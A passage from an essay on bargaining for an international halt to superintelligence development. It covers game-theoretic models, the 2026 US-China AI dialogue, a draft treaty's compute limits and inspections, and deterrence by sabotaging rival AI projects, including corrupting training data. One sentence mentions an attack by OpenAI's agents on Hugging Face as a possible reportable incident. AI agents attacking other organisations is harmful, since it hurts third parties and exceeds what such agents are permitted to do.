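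A promise to share benefits is a much stronger inducement to sign the halt if it protects only those who sign. A race is then still worth 0 to the government, and the highest chance of cheating it will tolerate rises to 75%. If the promise applies to everyone, it also makes losing a race less frightening, so a race is worth 0.28 and the limit rises only to 40%.

There is a case for promising compensation even to actors who don't join the halt. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more precautions when they mind losing less, so promising compensation to everyone would make a race safer if the halt failed. But it would also give actors less reason to join the halt, so negotiators have to choose which goal to favor.

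A rival that broke the halt might also break the promise. If the fearful government thinks a members-only promise has a 50% chance of holding, the rival's victory is worth −0.6 and the limit falls from 75% to 50%. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and a solemn declaration doesn't solve it. Each side could instead keep its nuclear deterrent and place some of its largest data centres on the other's territory, so that neither could seize everything without losing something valuable.

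Intrusive verification would reduce the chance of cheating. Inspectors could live at chip factories and data centres and have the right to enter any building at short notice. A government leading the race would still be hard to satisfy. If the fearful government had a 90% chance of winning any race that ended safely, it would tolerate only a 2.5% chance of cheating, or 5% with the members-only promise.

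These guarantees do nothing for the hostile government, which isn't looking for safety. But it valued a race at 0.49 and a halt at 0.40, so a concession worth a little more than 0.09 on another issue, perhaps a border dispute, would be enough to make it prefer a halt. The government that would rather see everyone dead than let its rival survive preferred a race to a halt by 0.48, and it is hard to think of a border concession worth that much.

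### Later dates and a divided future

A successionist who discounts the future by 3% a year valued a thirty-year halt at 0.22 and a race at 0.40, partly because he doubted that the halt would end. A guaranteed end date would raise the halt's value to him to only 0.37, still less than the race. If twenty years of research improved the successor as much as thirty, a twenty-year halt with a guaranteed end would be worth 0.50 to him, and he would sign.

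Supporters of a permanently human world can't accept a bargain in which that world is certain to end. One participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* observes that holders of the "humanity forever" and "worthy successor" views both want to prevent obvious AI catastrophes, but may disagree profoundly about what should come next.

Supporters of a human world and successionists could settle their dispute by dividing the future by place. Suppose the first group would get 95% of what it wants from the nearest 1% of reachable space, while successionists value all space equally. If the first group takes that 1% and successionists take the rest, the first group gets 95% of what it wants and successionists get 99%. A coin flip for all of it would give each side only 50% in expectation.

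Such a bargain would be hard to enforce, because a civilisation of AIs that owned nearly every galaxy could take the remaining one whenever it liked. The human side would need guarantees built into the first superintelligence, and nobody knows how to build them. For now the parties can only promise to negotiate a division later, but even that gives both sides some reason to wait.

A division would still leave out people who oppose AI minds anywhere and people who want AI to grow everywhere. People who object to a global authority would ask, with good reason, who would guard the border.

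### Why indifference to catastrophe pays

Even when a bargain exists, the parties have to divide the gains from it, and the one that minds failure least tends to do best. The mathematician John Nash gave a standard account of this in 1950. Suppose A and B can share a surplus of 1 if they agree. If they don't, A gets d_A and B gets d_B, in the same units. Nash's solution is the split that maximises the product of their gains over these disagreement payoffs. If A's share is x, that means maximising

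(x − d_A) × (1 − x − d_B),

which gives

x = (1 + d_A − d_B) / 2.

Each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what the agreement adds. If both disagreement payoffs are 0, the split is even. If B's fear of a breakdown lowers its disagreement payoff to −0.4, A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3.

In a negotiation about AI, B's payoff from a breakdown might be −0.4 because a breakdown would lead to a race with a 40% chance of catastrophe, which B values at −1 and A at 0. If new evidence raises the chance to 80%, A's share rises to 0.9. The more dangerous AI looks, the more an indifferent party can demand in return for signing. If both sides feared a breakdown equally, each valuing it at −0.4, they would again split the surplus evenly, because only the difference between the two payoffs matters.

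Nash's solution assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and that neither refuses a deal out of pride. Real negotiators sometimes reject lopsided offers that would benefit them, which limits how much an indifferent party can demand.

The formula also gives parties that fear a breakdown a reason to hide it. If A and B both value a breakdown at −0.4, each gets 0.5 by being honest. Suppose A pretends to be indifferent and demands 0.7. It gains 0.2 if B gives in and loses 0.9 if B walks away, so the bluff is worthwhile only if B is more than 82% likely to give in. A party that was truly indifferent would lose only 0.5 from a breakdown, so the same demand would be worthwhile if B were more than 71% likely to give in. If both sides bluff, their demands total 1.4 and they end up in a race that neither wanted.

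Negotiators can discourage bluffing by offering compensation that only a sincere party would value. For example, funding for longevity research is worth a lot to someone who is dying, but very little to a company that mentions the sick merely to argue against regulation.

Extortion is harder to deal with. Forethought gives the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. In an ordinary trade, Bob would be glad that Alice existed. Here, the world is probably worse by his values than if she had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

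The same distinction between trade and extortion applies to AI. A company that accepts compensation for stopping work on superintelligence is trading if it would otherwise have built it, but extorting if it started a dangerous project so that somebody would pay it to stop. The two can look identical from outside, which is again the problem of counterfactual trust.

Ord notices this danger in his own proposal, since somebody might start eating meat in the hope that others would pay him to stop. He isn't very worried, because people would stop making such offers if they thought they did more harm than good. This is less reassuring for AI, because people who would otherwise refuse to pay may give in if the project might kill them. Compensation could be limited to companies and states that were already able to build the most capable models on some past date, so that nobody would gain by starting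 a new project.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think extortion could ruin much of the value of trade between value systems. On many moral views, bad outcomes count for more than good ones, so carrying out threats could cancel most of the good in the future even if people spent only a small part of their resources on it. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they own to people without such scruples. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires sacrifices, but admit they have not studied the subject in depth.

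### When an offer is an insult

Some people refuse more firmly when they are offered payment. A *sacred value* is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material goods. For *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki presented hypothetical peace deals to about 600 Israeli settlers, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. Each deal required the participants' side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land, in the settlers' case.

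Some participants saw only the basic deal, others saw it with a material benefit added, and others saw it with a symbolic sacrifice by the enemy. In the settlers' version of the sacrifice, Palestinians would give up their claimed right to return to the homes their families had left. Among participants who held the value sacred, the material benefit increased violent opposition to the deal, while the enemy's sacrifice reduced it.

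*Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?*, a study of young Israeli Jews, found that support for violence had more to do with people's sense of justice and meaning than with any practical benefit they expected. According to the study, the finding may not apply to other conflicts.

This evidence might apply only weakly to AI. The participants in both studies were living through a long and bloody conflict, and Ginges and colleagues asked members of the public about imaginary deals. Professional negotiators may be less easily offended. Superintelligence is also new, so most people have probably not had time to form sacred values about it.

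But some of the wishes in this debate already seem sacred. A cash dividend for accepting rule by AI would probably disgust someone who believes that humans must always govern themselves. Research on ageing is a safer offer to a dying negotiator, because it serves the value she is defending without putting a price on it.

Symbolic concessions could also help, provided the giver has to give up something to make them. Successionists could publicly accept that humans have a right to remain, and their opponents could accept that some AI minds might matter morally. An American statement that China need not stay in second place might do more to bring about a halt than a valuable tariff cut. These are extrapolations from a very different dispute, but researchers could test them cheaply with the same kind of survey.

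### Leaving and renegotiating

Victoria and Paul agreed that either could end their deal at any time, which makes it easy to sign. If Paul goes back to eating meat, Victoria stops donating and both are roughly where they started. Leaving a halt on AI development is more dangerous, because the party that leaves may already have prepared to race.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agreement would need a notice period longer than the time needed to build a dangerous model from scratch. That time depends on what the parties have done with their chips. If the chips are switched off in a warehouse, three months may be far too short.

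The same treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Anyone who fears that a temporary halt would become permanent can cite this precedent.

Renegotiation can also hurt the party that complies first. Suppose A and B both have a disagreement payoff of 0 and agree to split a gain of 1 evenly. A then dismantles its chip factories, which lowers its disagreement payoff to −0.4. By Nash's formula, B can now reopen the talks and demand 0.7 instead of 0.5. The parties should therefore disarm at the same pace, and the agreement should list the terms that they may reopen.

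The parties also need a rule for what happens if a review ends without agreement. If the halt lapses unless everyone renews it, the party that least fears a race can demand something from the others in return for its signature at each renewal. If the halt continues unless everyone agrees to end it, a single supporter of a permanently human world can make it last forever, so the dying will refuse to sign at the outset. Extending the halt for up to two more years while the parties keep talking would reduce both problems without removing either.

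### What the United States and China have agreed

Governments that want very different things from AI can still make a limited agreement, such as setting up a way to warn each other about accidents. Neither gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack, and neither has to give up its position in the AI race to share warnings. Even a hostile government would sign such an agreement, because an accidental war is a bad way to pursue its aims.

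The AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 is an example. The first session took place during the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks, as a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from UDN. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year.

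The two governments describe even their AI dialogue differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry kept calling it AI. Asked whether the dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, a ministry spokesman said China would continue it but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

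Setting out the American aims in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States and China should have no illusions about their differences, and that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

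EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that no public statement specifies who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Without a shared definition of a serious incident, each government can decide for itself what to report and will be tempted to leave out anything embarrassing. It is unclear, for instance, whether the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would have qualified.

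Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But no written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

China's account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency's report that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It adds that Xi agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump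 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the new understanding.

All of this is weak evidence that either government would accept a halt. The exchange of testing methods could be the most useful part. If both governments ran the same tests on their models and saw the same results, they would have fewer reasons to disagree about the danger, and it would be easier to tell whether a refusal came from beliefs or preferences. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. UDN reports that both governments have confirmed 27 November for the next session.

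Holding the dialogue inside the trade talks makes a larger bargain easier, because the same officials can offer concessions on other subjects. The United States could offer chips in exchange for Chinese restraint, but that would also speed up the race, and Bessent says that China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 processors it can already buy under licence. Washington is instead tightening access to AI chips, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the strains on the relationship.

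Tariff cuts are a better concession to offer, since they add no computing power to either side. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that earlier meetings produced a $30 billion framework for reducing tariffs. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, a few weeks after Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami.

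## Going ahead without the unwilling

Some parties will refuse every offer the others can make. The others can then abandon the halt, or go ahead without those parties and try to keep them from building superintelligence. The best argument for going ahead is that a halt needs only the parties that can build superintelligence, and very few countries can. Requiring unanimity would let any party with irreconcilable preferences veto the halt, however weak that party is.

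Being able to go ahead also lowers the price of including people. In the earlier bargaining example, A was indifferent to a breakdown and B feared one, so A took 0.7 of the gains. Suppose that B could halt successfully with other partners instead, and that this would be worth 0.3 to it rather than −0.4. By the same formula, A would get only 0.35. (The numbers in this section's examples are illustrative.)

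### How many parties a halt needs

Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts the goods that benefit every country by how countries supply them. Some depend on total effort. Slowing climate change is one, and a review of the book observes that it can succeed without Monaco and Montenegro because they emit so little. Others depend on the weakest link. Polio eradication fails if a single country lets the virus circulate, because it can spread from there. A third kind needs only a single best effort, such as one country deflecting an asteroid that threatens everyone.

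A halt to building superintelligence is like polio eradication in that a single holdout can undo it. If ten countries could build superintelligence and nine stopped, the nine might gain only some time. Emissions cuts are different, because nine of ten equal polluters can achieve nine-tenths of the benefit without the tenth. A halt does not depend on countries that cannot build superintelligence, so the first step is to count those that can.

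Suppose one outsider has a 2% chance each year of building superintelligence. Over ten years, its chance of succeeding is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With three such outsiders, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The table extends the calculation, assuming the outsiders' chances are independent of one another.

| Yearly chance for each outsider | One outsider, ten years | Three outsiders, ten years | Ten outsiders, ten years |
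|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 6% | 18% |

Making superintelligence ten times harder for ten outsiders to build achieves about as much as persuading nine of them to join. The length of time matters as much as the number of outsiders. Even one outsider with a 2% chance of success each year has a 45% chance of succeeding within thirty years.

The smallest workable coalition is therefore the smallest group whose members still prefer a halt after allowing for what outsiders might do. The fearful government in the earlier example would accept a halt if the chance of losing to a cheat was below 37.5%. If it fears an outsider's victory as much as a cheat's, it would accept a ten-year halt with one outsider that has a 2% chance of winning each year, but not with three such outsiders.

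Controlling chips is the main way to reduce the number of links. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few companies the supply depends on. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print them. Two or three companies make most of the special memory that the chips need. An advanced AI chip has to pass through all these stages, so a coalition that controls one of them can cut off supply. The Netherlands may therefore matter more to a halt than countries with many more AI researchers.

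This control has gaps. China is developing its own chip industry, and nobody can recall the chips already sold. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, though it might take longer to reach superintelligence. A coalition would thus have to achieve a 2% yearly chance through enforcement and can't assume that outsiders start there.

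### A draft agreement built around two countries

Scher and colleagues work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their draft, published in November 2025, is the most detailed plan for a halt of this kind. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the halt. The Council could act only if its members agreed, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that managed the details. Other countries could join the agreement, and perhaps later the Council.

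The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The H100 in the table is an Nvidia chip, and the times assume efficient use.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | A week to two years |
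| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden | More than two years |

The ceiling is lower than the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time. People could keep using models trained before the agreement, but could use no more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. Inspectors could then watch the chips with cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the reported work. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing AI services.

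The draft also restricts research. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. Limiting chips without limiting research would therefore work for only a few years.

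Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members. Even a government that doubted the danger would have a reason to join, because members could buy chips and use them under supervision. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to say publicly what would make them stop, and could not annex territory or use the danger as a pretext for changing a government.

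A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. These terms are far stricter than the nuclear treaty's, which require three months' notice. It is hard to imagine a superpower complying if it were leaving in order to race.

The agreement has a similar weakness at its core, because its rules bind the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, less tightly than they bind outsiders. Any member can request a surprise inspection, but the Council must approve it by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The other would still have its own spies, the technical body's records and the threat of force.

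### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject a voluntary moratorium because they think armed forces want exactly the abilities it would forbid. They expect restraint to come from *mutual assured AI malfunction*, modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate the world with AI may lose control of the system or succeed, and either outcome threatens its rivals' survival. Its rivals will therefore wreck the project before it is ready, and a state that foresees this may not start.

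The rivals could begin by spying on the developers, then corrupt training data or make chips fail in ways that look like bad luck. If that did not work, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then use missiles. The last step would be to threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by moving it underground, since construction could take three to five times as long, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

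Hendrycks and colleagues object to a moratorium mainly because nobody would enforce it. The draft by Scher and colleagues largely meets this objection by providing for inspectors and authorising force. But Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades, whereas Scher and colleagues want a halt to last as long as the danger does.

In Barrett's terms, a halt depends on the weakest link, but sabotage can succeed through a single best effort. If three rivals each have a 50% chance of finding and disabling a project, it has a 12.5% chance of surviving. The disadvantage is that the most nervous rival decides what counts as dangerous. If each rival has a 10% chance in a given year of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for superintelligence, there is a 27% chance that at least one attacks it that year.

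Shared shutdown switches could make it safer to go ahead without the unwilling. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials might install devices that let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. If many countries took part, a minority vote, perhaps 30% of members, could be enough to trigger a shutdown. In a group of twenty, any six members could then stop a dangerous project, even if the country running it had enough friends to outvote them, but six hostile members could also shut down a harmless one.

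Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence the default, but it depends on rivals being alarmed. A government that thinks the danger is a hoax has less reason to attack anyone's project and may not expect an attack on its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI might also make covert sabotage impossible by improving surveillance and computer security. States could then enforce restraint only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

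### Threats that punish and measures that deny

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their kind of deterrence requires "rational actors". For terrorists and other unpredictable groups, they would rely on keeping chips and models out of reach. But whether a threat to retaliate works also depends on what an actor wants. It would fail against a government that would rather see everyone dead than leave its rival standing, even if that government were rational.

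In the earlier example, that government valued a halt at −0.2 and catastrophe at 0. Threatening to answer any attempt to build superintelligence with all-out nuclear war would not deter it, because it would prefer the war to the halt. The dying negotiator is also hard to threaten. She has about five years left, so even a threat to kill her puts little at stake compared with her hope of living for centuries.

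Measures that make an attempt likely to fail may not deter it. Suppose that a shortage of chips and repeated sabotage leave the hostile government with a 5% chance of completing its project. If completing it is worth 0.28, the value the government placed on a race, an attempt is worth 0.05 × 0.28 + 0.95 × (−0.2) = −0.176. This is still slightly better than the −0.2 it would get by not trying, so the government keeps trying. The others should expect to keep up these measures for as long as the government wants the same thing.

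| Measure | How it works | Effect on an actor that does not fear annihilation |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips | Denies success | Works, unless the actor can make or smuggle them |
| Covert sabotage | Denies success | Works until the actor learns to prevent it |
| Bombing a data centre | Denies success | Stops the project for a time, but the actor may retaliate |
| Economic sanctions | Mostly punish | Work only if the actor cares about wealth |
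| Threatening nuclear war | Punishes | Fails, and may even encourage the actor |

Bombing a data centre can deny its owner the use of it, whether or not the owner is afraid, but an owner without fear is more likely to fire back. Denial is safest when the target has little to retaliate with, or when it happens long before a crisis, as when chips are withheld.

### Cuba in October 1962

The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis without Fidel Castro, the leader who seemed most willing to risk a war. On 26 October 1962, four days after President Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, Castro (1962) told Khrushchev in *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* that he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. He advised that if the Americans invaded to occupy the island, the Soviet Union must never let them launch the first nuclear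 strike. An invasion would be the time to end the danger forever, he wrote, "no matter how hard and terrible such a solution would be" (translation from the Los Angeles Times' *Castro Urged Soviet Nuclear Attack in ’62*).

That headline overstates Castro's advice, which applied only if Cuba was invaded. Deseret News' *Letter Shows Castro Opposed Pre-emptive Strike Against U.S* (1990) understates it, since he was plainly recommending a nuclear strike in some circumstances. He appears to have preferred a war that would probably have destroyed Cuba to an American occupation. The letter does not show that he would have rejected peace with an undefeated United States.

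According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), Castro did not know that Khrushchev had already suggested to Kennedy that the Soviets might withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. Two days later, Khrushchev wrote to Castro, presenting Kennedy's promise as a guarantee of Cuba's safety (*Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro*, 1962). Castro had no part in the talks, but the settlement gave him some of what he wanted.

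Khrushchev had also agreed that the United Nations could verify the removal of the missiles, but Castro refused to allow inspectors on the island. The two powers found substitutes that did not need his permission. American aircraft photographed the dismantled launch sites, and Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that the Americans could count them. Kennedy ended the blockade on 20 November, after Khrushchev also agreed to withdraw his bombers. Kennedy never made his promise not to invade a formal guarantee, partly because there had been no inspections on the ground.

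The substitutes were good enough to confirm that the missiles had left, but they did not reveal the dozens of short-range nuclear weapons that Soviet forces also had in Cuba. Washington did not know about these weapons, which Moscow later chose to take home. An inspection on the ground might have found them, depending on where the inspectors looked.

Castro could also have wrecked the settlement before it was complete. Khrushchev complained to him that an American spy plane had been shot down on 27 October, although a Soviet crew had fired the missile. In *Letter from Fidel Castro to Khrushchev*, Castro (1962) defended Cuba's air defences, arguing that American flights had become a real danger. A party with no say in an agreement may still be able to start the war that the agreement is meant to prevent.

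The case supports going ahead without an unwilling party when a willing power controls the dangerous equipment. Khrushchev could remove the missiles because they were his, and Cuba could not build replacements. A small country that hosts data centres full of foreign-owned chips would be in a similar position. But a trained model is a file that somebody can copy, and nobody can count the copies the way they can count missiles on a ship's deck. The two powers also needed their substitute checks for only a few weeks, while a halt might need them for decades. Above all, both powers wanted the Cuban settlement, and leaving Castro out would not have helped if Khrushchev had shared his preferences.

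### When the unwilling party is a leading power

The United States is now in Khrushchev's position, and its president says he opposes anything that would stifle superintelligence. If every other country stopped, America's leading companies could still build it. The other countries would have given up their own chance to build it, and the risk of catastrophe would remain.

The first of three possible replies is that other countries could withhold what American companies need. In principle, Taiwan could stop supplying processors, and the Netherlands could stop supplying the machines used to make them. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and American firms supply many parts of the chip industry. A chip embargo against the United States is therefore very unlikely.

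The second is sabotage, which doesn't require the target's consent. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to use it against each other, so it is the only form of exclusion in their plan or the draft that could plausibly stop the United States or China. It might gain time, but an open attack on a nuclear power's most valuable industry could start the war that a halt is supposed to help avoid.

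The third is to wait for the leading power to change its mind. Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign in 2025, and propose starting with openness and confidence-building measures. An agreement ready to sign would be useful after an accident or an election. This is good advice, but it still depends on the leading power eventually joining.

Going ahead without an unwilling party is much more practical when that party is a company inside a willing country. A government can use ordinary laws and courts to take chips away from a company founder who wants to live forever, or from a successionist who runs a laboratory, because neither has an army. So whether the dying negotiator can block a halt depends mostly on whether she leads a company or a superpower.

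### Secret projects

A ban could also drive development underground, where developers would take fewer precautions and outsiders could not check their work. Suppose open development has a 50% chance of producing superintelligence within ten years and a 30% chance of catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 15%. If superintelligence built in secret is twice as likely to cause a catastrophe, a ban reduces the risk as long as the chance that somebody builds it in secret during those ten years is below 25%. With one secret developer who has a 2% chance of succeeding each year, the total risk under a ban would be about 11%, but with three it would be about 27%, which is higher than the risk without a ban.

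A coalition could find large hidden projects more easily than small ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate clusters of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be very hard to find. They also note that the most important researchers may number only in the hundreds. Governments could interview them, watch for sudden job changes, and offer asylum to anyone who reported a secret project.

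These methods would make a large secret project hard to run, but not impossible. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them, and it took defectors to reveal how large the programme was. A data centre gives off more heat than a laboratory, which should make it easier to find. A new way of developing AI that needed only a few researchers and ordinary computers would be much harder to detect, as Scher and colleagues admit.

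### War and policing

Scher and colleagues cite several attacks on weapons programmes as precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq, their other main example, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Governments were usually more cautious when stronger countries were involved. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack. After North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions, which did not stop the programme.

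A single strike can look justified when a series of them would not. Suppose that bombing a project would cut the risk of catastrophe over ten years from 20% to 2%, and that each strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that would be just as bad. One strike would be worth the risk. But if the target rebuilds every two years, the coalition needs five strikes, and the chance that at least one starts a war is about 23%, which is more than the 18 points of risk they remove. Bombing therefore makes more sense when it leads quickly to inspections or a change of policy than when it is used as a permanent way to enforce a halt.

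Countries would also have to enforce a halt at home. The draft would penalise forbidden research and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea. They consider it necessary here because, if algorithms kept improving, even home computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They hope the restrictions can be fairly narrow and do very little damage outside AI. They also say an uncontrolled race could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people, which would threaten freedom far more than the restrictions.

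That comparison is persuasive if a race would end that way. It is less reassuring about how governments would use their powers in the meantime. An official who can decide which computer science counts as dangerous can also use that power to harass scientists he dislikes, particularly in a country without independent courts. Supporters of a halt could reduce the risk by requiring published rules, a right of appeal and regular expiry dates for police powers, even if the halt itself has no expiry date.

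### Legitimacy

Under the draft, the United States and China could change the rules for all members. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend review conferences, but they would have no vote. Fair or not, this could make the halt harder to enforce. A government that had no part in writing the rules has less reason to report smugglers or send its best inspectors, and its voters may admire a neighbour that defies the two superpowers.

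The usual reply is that unequal agreements can still attract members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else, yet it has 191 parties. Many joined because they also feared their neighbours' bombs and wanted help with nuclear power. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever signing, and North Korea signed, withdrew and built them too. Although the world has survived these four failures, it might not survive even one failure of a halt on superintelligence.

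A coalition could earn more support by giving outsiders benefits before asking them to follow its rules. It could share medical AI and warnings about accidents with every country, and publish the evidence behind any accusation. Offers of council seats need more care, because if countries earned a seat by becoming able to build superintelligence, ambitious governments would have a reason to get close to building it. Giving seats to countries that supply chips or inspectors would widen the coalition without rewarding the conduct it is trying to prevent.

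## Changing what people want

A coalition that can neither satisfy a leading power nor stop it has to hope that the power will come round. People often call this changing its preferences, but a country can come round in four ways, and only one of them alters what anybody wants. The hostile government from the earlier example shows the difference. It wanted its rival beaten, valued a race at 0.49 and a halt at 0.40, and refused to sign. (The numbers in this section's examples are illustrative.)

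| What changes | Example | Value of a race | Value of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The government learns that the risk of catastrophe is 50%, not 30% | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Incentives | Its rival offers a concession worth 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Values | It stops minding that its rival is undefeated | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| The people who decide | Voters replace it with a government that never minded | 0.49 | 0.60 |

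The country signs in every row, so nobody could tell from the signature what had changed, but the differences appear later. A government that signed because it feared catastrophe will want to race again if new research brings the estimated risk back to 30%. A government that signed for a concession will leave when the concession ends, and a friendlier government can lose the next election. Only a change of values would lead the same people to keep the halt without a concession at the original level of risk.

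Political scientists make a similar distinction when they ask why states obey international rules. Checkel's *Why Comply?* describes one camp that stresses coercion, material incentives and the weighing of gains against losses, and another that stresses social learning and norms. China's entry into nuclear arms control is a good case for comparing them, because its government once seemed unafraid of nuclear war but later signed treaties limiting its own weapons.

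### Mao on surviving a nuclear war

In November 1957 Mao Zedong told a conference of Communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, or even half. According to *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957), he recalled telling the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that "the other half will still remain, but imperialism will be destroyed completely". He said the population would recover within a century.

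The rest of the speech doesn't support the suspicion, raised by remarks like these, that Mao would rather see everyone dead than leave his enemies standing. He called such a war "very scary" and said that the other side would be the one to impose it. He wanted fifteen years of peace because he expected that by then the Soviet Union would have overtaken the United States, China would have overtaken England, and nobody would dare attack them. He was also describing a war that half of humanity would survive, whereas Nehru thought nobody would. The two men had different beliefs about what the bombs would do, and the speech doesn't show what Mao would have wanted if he had shared Nehru's view.

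He may also have been bluffing. China had no atomic bomb in 1957, and a weak country gains by seeming unafraid. In September 1958, during a crisis over islands near Taiwan, Mao told Chinese officials that the Americans feared war, that the Chinese feared it too, and that what mattered was who feared it more (*Speech, Mao Zedong at the Fifteenth Meeting of the Supreme State Council*, 1958). In Nash's bargaining formula, too, the side that minds a breakdown less gets the better deal.

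In January 1965 the American journalist Edgar Snow asked Mao whether the bomb was still a "paper tiger". Mao replied that this had been a figure of speech, and that nuclear war was certainly not a good thing. But Snow reports in *Interview with Mao* that Mao did not want him to deny, on Mao's behalf, the rumour that China counted on its huge population to survive a nuclear war. Mao may have wanted to keep the rumour alive as a bluff, or because he half believed it.

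### From refusal to signature

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China refused to join. Six days later it proposed that every country destroy its nuclear weapons and stop all tests, including underground ones, according to the *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. When China tested its first bomb in October 1964, its government (1964) called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world".

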